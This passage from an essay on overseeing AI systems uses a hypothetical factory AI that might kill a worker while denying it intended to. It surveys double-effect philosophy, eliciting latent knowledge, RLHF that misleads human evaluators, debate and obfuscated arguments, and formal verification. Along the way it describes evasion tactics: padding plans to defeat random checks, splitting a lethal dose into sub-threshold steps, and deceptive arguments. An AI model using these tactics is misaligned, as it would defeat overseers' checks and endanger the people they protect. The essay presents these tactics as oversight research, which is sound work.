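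Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, asked how to tell which side of this line an act falls on. In her example, a fat man leading a party of explorers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth while floodwater rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite. Foot imagines them arguing, "We didn't want to kill him … only to blow him into small pieces." She thought defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would have considerable difficulty explaining where to draw the line. People may want an event under one description and not under another, she wrote, but that does not turn it into two events. And if someone insists that the blast and the death are two events, they are much too close for the doctrine to separate them. The closeness problem is the problem of specifying how close two events must be before the doctrine can no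 longer separate them.

The AI's answer about the compounds has the same form as the explorers' excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the problem has no clear resolution, and *Niebezpieczne związki* (Chyrowicz 2023) still surveys the proposals more than fifty years after Foot's article.

### Three attempts to say what the agent intends

Bennett made the excuse harder to dismiss. His terror bomber says that he needs the civilians only to look dead for long enough to demoralize the enemy, and that their actual deaths are therefore a side effect. FitzPatrick replies that the bomber planned to make them look dead by killing them, so killing was his means. It makes no difference that he would have been just as pleased if a miracle had only knocked them unconscious, because he couldn't bring that about and dropped lethal bombs instead.

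A more careful bomber, however, can say that he intended the bombs only to affect people's bodies enough to make them look dead. Bennett took such results to show that the idea of intending something as a means lacks a firm theoretical basis, and he proposed that moral judgement of particular acts should not rely on it. His proposal makes the bomber's excuse irrelevant, but it also gives up the contrast between him and the tactical bomber that the doctrine was meant to explain.

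In 1989, Warren Quinn tried to keep the contrast by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further his purpose through their involvement, and whether that involvement harms them. He called this direct agency and thought it needed a stronger justification than other harmful agency, though it wasn't always wrong. Bennett's bomber exercises direct agency whatever he says about the civilians' deaths, because he needs them to be under his bombs. The explorers do too, because they need the fat man to be in the blast.

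FitzPatrick found a case that Quinn's revision handles badly. A bomber learns that a city's population has left without the enemy government's knowledge. He plans to bomb the empty city so that the government, watching from afar, will believe that a huge number of people have died. At the last minute he discovers that everyone has come back, and he bombs the city anyway. He needed only the sight of the destruction, and the people's presence did nothing to help him, so Quinn has to class him with the person who turned the trolley. The AI in bay 4 could defend itself in the same way. If it scheduled the operation while the bay was empty and left the schedule unchanged when a man walked in, overseers could confirm from the log that his presence played no part in the plan.

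FitzPatrick's own answer depends on whether the intended result causes the harm or constitutes it. The trolley's being on the side track only causes the death of the man standing there. But when dynamite blows a man to bits, his being blown to bits constitutes his being killed, and the explosion causes both. An agent who knows that a result constitutes a harm can't aim at the result without aiming at the harm. On this view, the explorers aim at the harm, and so does the bomber of the reoccupied city, because destroying an area includes destroying whoever is inside it, much as erasing a computer file erases the text in it. The AI does too, if the compounds it means to disperse are the worker's body.

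The account is weaker where death comes later. FitzPatrick considers a woman who cuts an attacker to distract him while she escapes, foreseeing that he will bleed to death the next day. The cut and the death are separate events, so he allows that she intends only the cut. He accepts that some cases between this one and the cave are unclear, but he compares them to dusk, which doesn't stop anyone from telling day from night. That is a fair defence of a moral theory, but it is less reassuring to an overseer, because an AI that wanted to deny intending a death could choose a method from the unclear range, such as a vapour that makes a worker let go of a lever at once and kills him overnight.

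FitzPatrick also limits his account to natural connections. If a university rule makes anyone with a failing grade ineligible for financial aid, a teacher who dislikes the rule can fail a student without intending to cut off the student's aid. The account is therefore less useful for boundaries that depend on human rules, such as the edge of someone's property.

### What only the agent can see

Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001), in *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, by contrast, defend a very narrow account of intention. In their view, people intend exactly what is in the proposal they adopt when they deliberate, which consists of their purpose and the means they have chosen to reach it. A farmer who castrates calves to make them fat and manageable also sterilizes them, but he doesn't intend their sterility because it does nothing for his purpose. A second farmer might castrate his calves in order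 to sterilize them, using the same movements as the first.

This account covers the case of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his friends. The shrapnel kills him, but he chose to shield them, not to die. Finnis and colleagues are stricter in another of their cases, where a spy pushes his house guest over a cliff to keep her quiet. He deeply regrets it as he does it, and he retches with self-disgust when he checks that she is dead. They say he still intends her death, because he chose it as his means. FitzPatrick agrees that regret shows only that the agent did not want the death for its own sake.

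Most readers will find the case of craniotomy hard to accept. Surgeons once used this operation when a fetus's head was too large for delivery and both mother and child would otherwise die. The surgeon crushed the skull so that the body could pass. According to Finnis and colleagues, the surgeon need only intend to change the dimensions of the skull and remove the body, because the death contributes nothing and the procedure would be the same if the fetus were already dead. By the same reasoning, the explorers could say that they meant only to change the dimensions of the fat man.

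Porter (1996) objected that if the agent's perspective settles the matter, an agent can describe any act by whatever good it serves and call the harm a side effect. Finnis and colleagues answer that the agent's proposal is a fact that later talk does not change. A man who uses an assailant's attack as an opportunity to kill an old enemy intends to kill, even if every witness sees self-defence. But they also say that nobody else can ever observe the proposal, though others can often infer parts of it. They add that people explaining their own actions tend to leave out the means they would rather not be known for. An honest surgeon may know what she intends, but the supervisor in the factory has to rely on the account of the system whose honesty is in question.

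The three accounts give different verdicts on deaths that nobody disputes. Applied to three ways the worker might die, they come out as follows.

| What the AI does | Quinn | FitzPatrick | Finnis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a crusher to clear a chute in which he is jammed | Direct agency | Death intended | Side effect |
| Flattens everything in the bay, where he happens to be | Not direct agency | Death intended | Side effect |
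| Gasses him so that he drops a lever, foreseeing his death the next day | Direct agency | Side effect | Side effect |

### Shared concepts, disputed verdicts

The dispute over craniotomy comes close to a test of whether sharing a concept of a person is enough for people to agree on what counts as a direct killing. The Catholic scholars involved disagreed about whether a craniotomy is one, even though they agreed that the fetus is a person and that directly killing an innocent person is always wrong. They also agreed on what the surgeon does and what happens next. Many agreed about a related case too, in which a surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus and the fetus dies.

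The critic Kevin Flannery made the same objection that the supervisor would make. He argued that one can keep the killing out of the surgeon's intention only by artificially redescribing the operation as "cranium-narrowing". Finnis and colleagues replied that what the surgeon intends depends on the proposal in the surgeon's deliberation, not on the descriptions that observers may prefer. *Regarding the Nature of the Object* argues against them that what an agent chooses always includes the essential matter of the act. Rhonheimer (2011), in *Vital Conflicts, Direct Killing, and Justice*, accuses critics on Flannery's side of assuming a physical notion of directness without arguing for it. According to *Magisterial teaching on vital conflicts*, the Church's teaching authority has in practice tolerated this debate among faithful scholars for forty years.

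These people had the concept, the facts and a common rule, and as far as anyone can tell they were arguing in good faith. They disagreed over whether the verdict survives argument, which is the fourth of the five conditions. An AI with something to gain could borrow respectable arguments that either side has already written.

The supervisor also can't simply trust her sense that the AI meant to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. It suggests comparing someone who turns a trolley onto a workman to save five others with someone who does it to save a rare wildflower. Readers who say that only the second person intended the workman's death are letting their moral judgement decide what was intended, since his death is no more useful to one plan than to the other. Porter similarly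 suspected that Grisez's distinctions served to justify verdicts he had already reached. If the supervisor decides that the AI's plan is wrong because it intends a death, the AI can ask whether she attributed the intention because she already thought the plan was wrong.

### Judging by what happens to the worker

She can avoid that argument by adopting a rule about the worker's body: no operation may crush, cut or pierce anyone in the bay. The rule ignores what the AI intended, as Critch's measure of infiltration did. All three accounts in the table are compatible with such a rule, because none of them treats an unintended death as automatically acceptable. Finnis and colleagues discuss a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on the aircraft. They hold that he does not intend the passengers' deaths but that causing them is still gravely wrong. Foot compares merchants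 who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil with gravediggers who sell it to get more business. She counts both as murderers, though only the gravediggers need anyone to die.

Some philosophers go further and deny that intention affects whether an act is permissible. They think it bears on how well the agent reasoned. McMahan (2009) reports that the consensus in favour of double effect had dissolved over the preceding forty years. If the critics are right, the supervisor can stop the press without first determining what the AI intended.

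Judging by the visible act has an old precedent. Finnis and colleagues quote the legal historian David Daube, who thought that some early laws treated anyone who killed with a direct blow, or with a piece of iron, as a murderer because courts had no practical way to establish intent. Daube wrote that such laws did justice in the great majority of cases but occasionally caught an innocent person. A supervisor who makes the same kind of mistake and stops an innocent AI usually loses only some production.

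The rule is harder to keep when stopping would also harm people, as when the AI says that a halt would burst a boiler and kill eleven people next door. Foot replaced double effect with a distinction between the duty not to injure people and the generally weaker duty to help them. The driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which track to take will injure someone either way, so he should injure as few people as possible. Foot thought it different for a judge to have an innocent man executed to pacify a mob, because the judge would be injuring one person in order to help others. The AI is in the judge's position if the boiler is failing for reasons unrelated to the AI, but closer to the tram driver's if its own operation is about to burst the boiler. It therefore has an incentive to describe the danger next door as an injury that it would itself inflict. At least the supervisor can investigate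 why the boiler is failing, which is easier than investigating an intention.

### Consent and surgery

A flat ban on piercing skin would also stop the medic with the adrenaline and every surgeon. Double effect does not justify exempting them, because a surgeon who amputates a leg has chosen the cut as her means and can't call it a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that double effect also cannot explain why risky operations are permissible when the surgeon deliberately exposes the patient to a risk of death because it is lower than the risk he faces without surgery. In discussing care for the dying, it adds that consent does not fit naturally under the weighing of benefits against harms.

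Quinn's *Reply to Boyle's "Who is entitled to Double Effect?"* (Cambridge University Press, online 2012) offers one candidate. It locates the special wrong of direct agency in subordinating a victim to purposes that the victim rightfully rejects or cannot rightfully accept. A patient who wants the tumour out accepts the surgeon's purpose as his own. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade has chosen the purpose his body serves, unlike one whom someone else shoves onto it. Shelly Kagan, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argues that the harm is intended as a means in both soldiers' cases. If he is right, the cases differ in the soldier's choice, not in anyone's intention toward him.

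The second half of Quinn's formula, about purposes that a victim cannot rightfully accept, means that consent is not always enough. The AI might produce a contract in which the worker agreed to bear the risks of bay 4, but his signature on general terms is poor evidence that he accepts being crushed today. Even if he clearly agreed to die for the production schedule, he might have had no right to accept that purpose, though Quinn's summary gives no way to identify such purposes.

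Critch's account of consent did not cover a worker who has collapsed and can neither accept nor reject anything. Medical practice offers a partial answer. Someone entitled to speak for the patient can decide, or the medical staff can follow the patient's earlier directive. When there is neither, the supervisor can ask whether the injection lowers the man's own risk and whether anything less harmful would work. The medic's injection passes this test, and the press fails it even if using the press would help the people next door.

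Consent can't cover every risk, though. Finnis and colleagues describe a party guest who drives home drunk to save the cost of a cab, then imagine him taking the same risk to get his hostess to hospital after she has a heart attack. The pedestrians he might hit haven't agreed to either trip, but the second may still be reasonable. A forklift also has some chance of hitting someone whenever it moves, so a rule against crossings needs a limit on acceptable risk, and people will disagree about where to set it.

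These additions give an AI new words to argue over: "accepted", "entitled" and "less harmful". But the supervisor can check a claim that the worker in bay 4 has agreed to something by asking the worker, whereas she has no comparable witness to what the AI intends.

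## Descriptions too complex for people to check

The third condition is that the overseer can translate the description in time. It can fail even when the AI tells the supervisor everything. Suppose the AI submits a truthful plan for a night's work in bay 4 that lists every valve setting and motor command, and the plan as a whole will kill the worker.

### A single step, a sum of steps, or unfamiliar concepts

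The crossing may be a single step in a very long plan. If the plan has 10,000 steps and the supervisor has time to check only 200, chosen at random, she has a 2% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, she would have to check 9,500. If the plan had 150 bad steps, 200 checks would find at least one about 95% of the time. Random checks are therefore a decent defence against a careless AI, whose mistakes would be scattered through the plan, but a poor one against an AI that needs only one crossing. The AI can also pad the plan with harmless steps. Adding 90,000 would reduce the chance that her 200 checks find the crossing to 0.2%.

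In other plans no single step is bad. Suppose the factory forbids any operation that releases more than 1% of a lethal dose of solvent vapour into an occupied bay, and the plan has 500 releases of 0.2% each, a fifth of the limit. If the worker's body doesn't clear the solvent between releases, he receives 500 × 0.2%, which is the whole lethal dose. The supervisor could read all 500 steps carefully and approve every one. A limit on the running total would catch this plan, and a clerk could apply it with a spreadsheet, but someone has to know which total to keep. If the AI divides the dose equally among five solvents that damage the same organ, separate totals for each solvent would reach only 20% and miss the combined harm.

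An overseer can also fail to evaluate a short plan because it uses concepts people lack, and more time or more checks don't help. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt a security camera's memory, under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the physics.

She might do better to ignore the steps and ask what will happen to the worker. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that this question could still make sense to her even when the plan does not. According to the essay, advanced AI systems will probably invent unfamiliar concepts in physics, mathematics and specialized work, but keep roughly human ones for everyday things such as people and dogs, because there may be no better way to predict what belongs to those categories. "The worker is alive at midnight" would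 then mean the same to the supervisor and the AI, whatever happens before then. An honest answer would also take account of all 10,000 steps and all 500 releases, but it is difficult to get one.

### An answer that matches what she would believe

In a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and colleagues call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People approve the sequence if the predicted footage ends with the diamond on its pedestal. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so a search for sequences that people approve might find one in which the diamond is gone and the camera shows a fake.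 The predictor's internal state must reflect the swap somehow, or the predictor could not have predicted the footage.

The obvious remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training examples have to be cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would score perfectly on them:

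- The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports where it is.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever people are right, so the training examples give no reason to prefer the translator. If the people who label the examples make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. The two reporters differ when a plan fools people, which is when the supervisor most needs an answer.

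Christiano and colleagues count a reporter as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. The AI in bay 4 could have the same concept of a living worker as the supervisor and still report that he is alive, because she would conclude that from her screens. The theorem in *Natural Latents* guarantees at most that a translation into her concepts exists. It gives no reason to expect training to find that translation instead of a simulation of her beliefs.

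The report then tries several repairs and looks for a way to defeat each. A person could plan the tampering in secret and label the result, knowing what happened even if observers don't. But a reporter could fit those labels by simulating an observer who checks every trick a human could have thought of, and it would still miss the attack based on unknown physics. AI assistants could teach people the physics, but that might take far more computation than training the predictor did, because a network can learn to predict something without anyone having to explain it. People could instead adopt the most predictive model of the world, but in the worst case that model contains nothing recognizable as a diamond or a robber.

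A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a simulator's answers vary little when the diamond always looks safe. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a counterexample to this proposal too. The reporter can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then describe that situation.

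Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject a method as soon as they can think of one case where it fails. Their counterexamples show that the training methods don't rule out a human simulator, but don't estimate how often training would produce one. The case where the model has no diamond in it also seems less worrying for the worker's body, which is plausibly a natural latent, than for his consent.

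### Evaluators before and after human-feedback training

Some experimental evidence suggests that training on human judgements can teach a model to satisfy the judges without improving its answers. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a stand-in for people, rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after this training, without telling them which were which.

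Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct, using a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and the model's argument for its answer. A separate group of ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run tests on it. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. For the reading questions, they tried two reward signals, one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers.

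| Task and reward signal | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the evaluators in the first row did worse than chance. The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The evaluators put no less effort into checking the programs from after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

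The programming result shows how this can happen without any instruction to mislead. In a pilot study, people had mostly used two or three simple tests to check programs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, its incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators depended even more on the tests. In the reading task, the model got better at inventing evidence or picking out misleading quotations. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

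These results are old and come from small models of about 7 billion parameters each, and systems have changed a great deal since. The evaluators also lacked time more than ability, because other people without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions. The experiment most resembles the situation of a supervisor with ten minutes to check a long plan containing one bad step. It doesn't test plans that people could never understand, and checking whether a program is correct is different from checking whether a man is dead. But understanding what "correct" meant did not protect these evaluators from error.

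### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

The supervisor might get help from a second AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other in short statements, with a person judging which gave the most true and useful information. Later versions break a large claim into smaller ones. The first AI says that both halves of the 10,000-step plan are harmless, the second picks a half to dispute, and they split that half again. After 14 rounds they reach a single step, which is all the supervisor has to judge. The same procedure works for the 500 releases of vapour if the AIs argue about the total dose in each half. Some experiments have found that debate makes judges more accurate.

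Debate also has a remedy for ambiguous wording. When Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was to save a copy of the debater at each statement and let the opponent question that copy, which has no access to the later debate. A copy of the factory AI would have to answer whether "redistribute" includes crushing without information about why the question was being asked. Dishonest debaters also made claims that were each correct but together gave a false impression, as the description "70 kg of water and carbon compounds" does. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by letting the opponent dispute the inference itself.

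Complexity was harder to deal with, because the second AI can pick the bad half of the plan only if it knows which half is bad. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument whose conclusion both sides know is wrong, although neither knows where it goes wrong. This is an obfuscated argument, a long one with a flaw that no available checker can locate.

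Barnes and Christiano illustrate obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor by known methods. An honest debater can use a quick test to show that it has prime factors smaller than itself. A dishonest one picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where a factor is. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that shape. Their physics questions worried them more, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every one they studied and saw no way to tell these from honest arguments.

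In their recipe, the debater repeatedly chooses sub-claims that would support his answer if the judge accepted them. Each sub-claim is probably true if his answer is right, but has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. If his answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, he can expect about five out of ten to be false, and the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand. He doesn't know which are false, so questioning him can't reveal them.

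Judges can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones are often long too. In one honest argument about physics, the debaters had written out around 30 claims and were less than half finished. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. An expert may be right for reasons that depend on concepts built up over years, and an argument that avoids those concepts can be enormously longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI systems, where a computation that is short for the AI can become too long to write out if a person has to be able to judge every step. Translating a plan into familiar terms can therefore make its description too long for anyone to check.

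In the factory, the second AI might have seen thousands of simulated shifts and know that plans like this one kill people, without being able to name the step that does it. The first AI replies that its opponent has looked at every part of the plan and found nothing wrong. To the supervisor, the second AI's warning looks the same as an unfounded complaint about a safe plan. Barnes and Christiano had no solution and concluded that people could trust an argument only if checking steps at random would turn up any flaw. The supervisor's random checks have only a 2% chance of doing that.

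### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks the problem down as before. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers the main question, for example by claiming that the plan leaves the worker unharmed. The estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. A random draw, weighted by that probability, comes out as true or false, and the prover gets a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
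2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a fixed number of sub-claims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Another random draw, using those probabilities, makes each sub-claim true or false, and the protocol works out what this implies for the claim above. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference is in the other direction. The estimator's score is the reverse.
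5. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with the estimator's probability for that sub-claim.
6. When the sub-claims are simple enough, a person judges the one the prover has chosen, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

The stakes usually rise from round to round, so the comparison with human judgement counts for the most.

Suppose the prover breaks its claim about the worker into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator treats each as equally likely to be the false one, so it assigns each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. It assigns a 0% chance to all ten being true together, which is consistent with its estimate that the plan is dangerous. The prover now has to show that one of the 90% figures is wrong. If it picks a sub-claim at random and argues that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of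 ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and arguing that 90% is too high does no better. The estimator has withstood the argument without locating the flaw. Under the older rules, it would have had to pick the false sub-claim, with a one in ten chance of being right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the protocol. First, a prover that can answer the questions correctly can guarantee itself a minimum average reward against any estimator, provided its argument is stable in a sense defined below. Second, for any prover, including a dishonest one with an unstable argument, some estimator can limit the average reward to about that minimum times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover trained to maximize its reward should therefore learn to answer correctly.

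An argument's stability limits how much more doubtful its conclusion can be than its sub-claims. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The paper's example is a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. The argument with ten sub-claims is less stable, with a ρ of 10, because its conclusion was certain to be wrong when each sub-claim had a 10% chance of being wrong.

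The difference between these numbers compounds over several rounds. The prover can split a 10,000-step plan into ten parts, then split each part into ten again, for four rounds in total. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. That is 4⁴ = 256 debates if every level of the argument is as stable as the drug example, but 10⁴ = 10,000 if every step has to be right, which is no improvement on reading the whole plan.

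The claim "No step harms the worker" depends on every step, so an estimator with a little doubt about each step can have a lot of doubt about the plan. An AI with a perfectly safe plan could therefore lose the debate. The protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this and describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not for safety.

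The AI might avoid a wrongful rejection by changing the plan so that the worker's life doesn't depend on every step. Suppose it adds a locked gate, a light curtain and a mechanical stop, any one of which would save him. The conclusion that he is safe is then no more doubtful than the claims that the individual barriers work, and ρ is 1. The prover would still need a stable argument that each barrier works. The paper has a similar example, in which a programmer writes enough tests for a large piece of code that doubt about any one of them matters little. This may be the theorem's most practical lesson for an overseer, since she can demand independent barriers without running a debate.

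The guarantees have other limits. They concern average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular plan. The estimator needs access to abilities like the prover's, so the supervisor cannot act as the estimator herself. Its computation also grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims, by a factor of 64 for two and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. Nobody could run that procedure, so ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave two problems to future work: people may make systematic errors when they judge the final claim, and debaters may hide information in the sub-claims.

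An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers, now among the paper's authors, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition.

### Checking the plan against a specification

davidad's reply to complexity is that people shouldn't have to judge the plan, or an argument about it. In a passage quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he proposes keeping very capable AI in a box and taking out only plans for bounded tasks over a limited time. Each plan must provably satisfy safety criteria, and one of these is that it does not violate the natural boundaries of humans. The supervisor would read the criteria, which form the specification, and software would check the proof.

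*Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of ARIA's programme (Ammann, revised May 2026), describes one form such a specification can take: an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. For bay 4 it might read: "Over the next eight hours, this plan raises the probability that anything crosses a person's boundary by at most one in a million." The specification stays this short however long the plan is, but the proof has to cover all 10,000 steps and, if the specification counts poisoning as a crossing, the combined effect of the 500 releases. The supervisor doesn't need to understand the physics the plan relies on, because the proof connects the plan to an outcome described in her terms. It's also much harder to get an exception from a proof checker than from a tired supervisor.

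The proof may be very hard to find but comparatively easy to check, and Ammann hopes that AI will find it. One promising form is a certificate, a compact mathematical object that a small trusted program can verify and whose existence implies that the system stays safe. There is a good precedent in software. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. The effort needed for proofs rose sharply with the size of the system, but Ammann expects AI to change that.

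But a proof about bay 4 applies only to a model of it. If the model has the worker on his break, the AI can validly prove that the press will crush nobody. The model might also leave out the duct that carries vapour in from bay 3, or assume that a man notices a smell he can't detect. The one-in-a-million limit is only as reliable as the model's probabilities. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs scale up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and she wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. She also proposes monitoring the real system for observations that don't fit the model, which might detect the worker when he walks in.

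The specification can also be wrong. An AI allowed to define the worker's interior could choose N, the variable that compares his condition with the action of the press, and prove that its plan doesn't affect N. If an AI also writes the world-model, the supervisor has to know that the variable labelled "person" tracks the man in the bay, which is the SmartVault problem again. She is still better off than before, because she no longer has to find the crossing in each plan within ninety seconds. People can examine a model and a specification at length, before anyone is waiting for a decision, and then use them for thousands of plans.

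Nobody has yet shown that this works for people's boundaries, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which might have tried, has changed direction. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in physical settings, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. In a November 2025 interview, published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, davidad said the agency had stopped its plan to fund specialized AI for this work because general AI systems were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for internet connections.

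By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper was less likely. The programme had moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into its mathematical tools and made cybersecurity its first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects continue, and Ammann now directs the £59 million programme while davidad has become an adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and further applications are open until 31 October, according to the autumn 2026 edition of *Safeguarded AI*. The May thesis lists dozens of systems that the tools might one day verify, from compilers to medical devices and robots working around people, but not a specification of a person's boundary.

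## Tests of whether AI systems and people draw the same boundaries

A specification that protects people in bay 4, or a direct question about whether anyone will be hurt, works only if the AI's model applies the word "person" to the same things the supervisor does. *Natural Latents* gives conditions under which a translation between the AI's concepts and the supervisor's must exist, but only experiments can show whether real systems come close to meeting them. Most of the relevant experiments use photographs and captions to compare concepts of ordinary objects. Models and people agree quite well on everyday examples, but much less well when researchers search for examples on which they differ.

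### Picking the odd one out

One comparison of people and AI systems uses a task from cognitive science in which a participant picks which of three images doesn't belong. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both pick the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers. The researchers treat the two images with the most similar lists as a pair and count the third as the model's choice.

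The underlying study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 473 people to three kinds of question. Coarse questions involved broadly different categories, fine questions involved subtle differences within one category, and class-boundary questions tested whether participants could tell where one category ends and another begins. The researchers measured how well people agreed by comparing each person's answer with the majority answer of the others. They scored each model on how often it matched the majority. Random guessing would score 33%.

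| Kind of question | Agreement among people | Models before retraining | Models after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Class boundary | 89.2% | 82.0–93.7% (classifiers and image–text models) | up to 93.2% |

A model can score higher than people do because the majority answer varies less than any one person's. People and many models largely agree on where categories of objects begin and end, but not every model did well on the class-boundary questions, and one trained to caption images scored 70.4%. "Boundary" here means the edge of a category, not the edge of a body, so a model might sort photographs of people and forklifts perfectly without representing where a driver ends and his seat begins.

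The coarse questions exposed a different weakness. Before retraining, one model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. This weakness would matter if the factory had a rule about living things, because an AI could tell a worker from a traffic cone but still treat the two as more alike than a worker and a horse. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that Google has since replaced, roughly matched the better vision models or did only slightly better, so training on language had not removed the problem.

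Muttenthaler and colleagues largely corrected this mismatch. They fitted a "teacher" model to people's answers to odd-one-out questions, used it to generate answers for a much larger set of images, and retrained other models on those answers. The retrained models represented lizards as more similar to other animals than before. This is encouraging for teaching human concepts to AI systems, but it also means that ordinary training had not produced the concept by itself.

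### Convergence between models

Researchers have done more work on whether AI systems are becoming more like one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks with different training data and purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. One of their tests uses 1,024 captioned images. For each image, researchers find the ten nearest images in a vision model's representation and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model's representation, then count how many of those images have their captions on the second list. Unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours, because each list contains 10 of the 1,023 other items.

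Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among the 1,024 items. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that these global measures can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. One reason is that larger models use more numbers to represent each item, which creates more similarity by chance. Another is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a good match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

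To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, measured the best match again, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language models' capability and their similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one global measure, but stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are.

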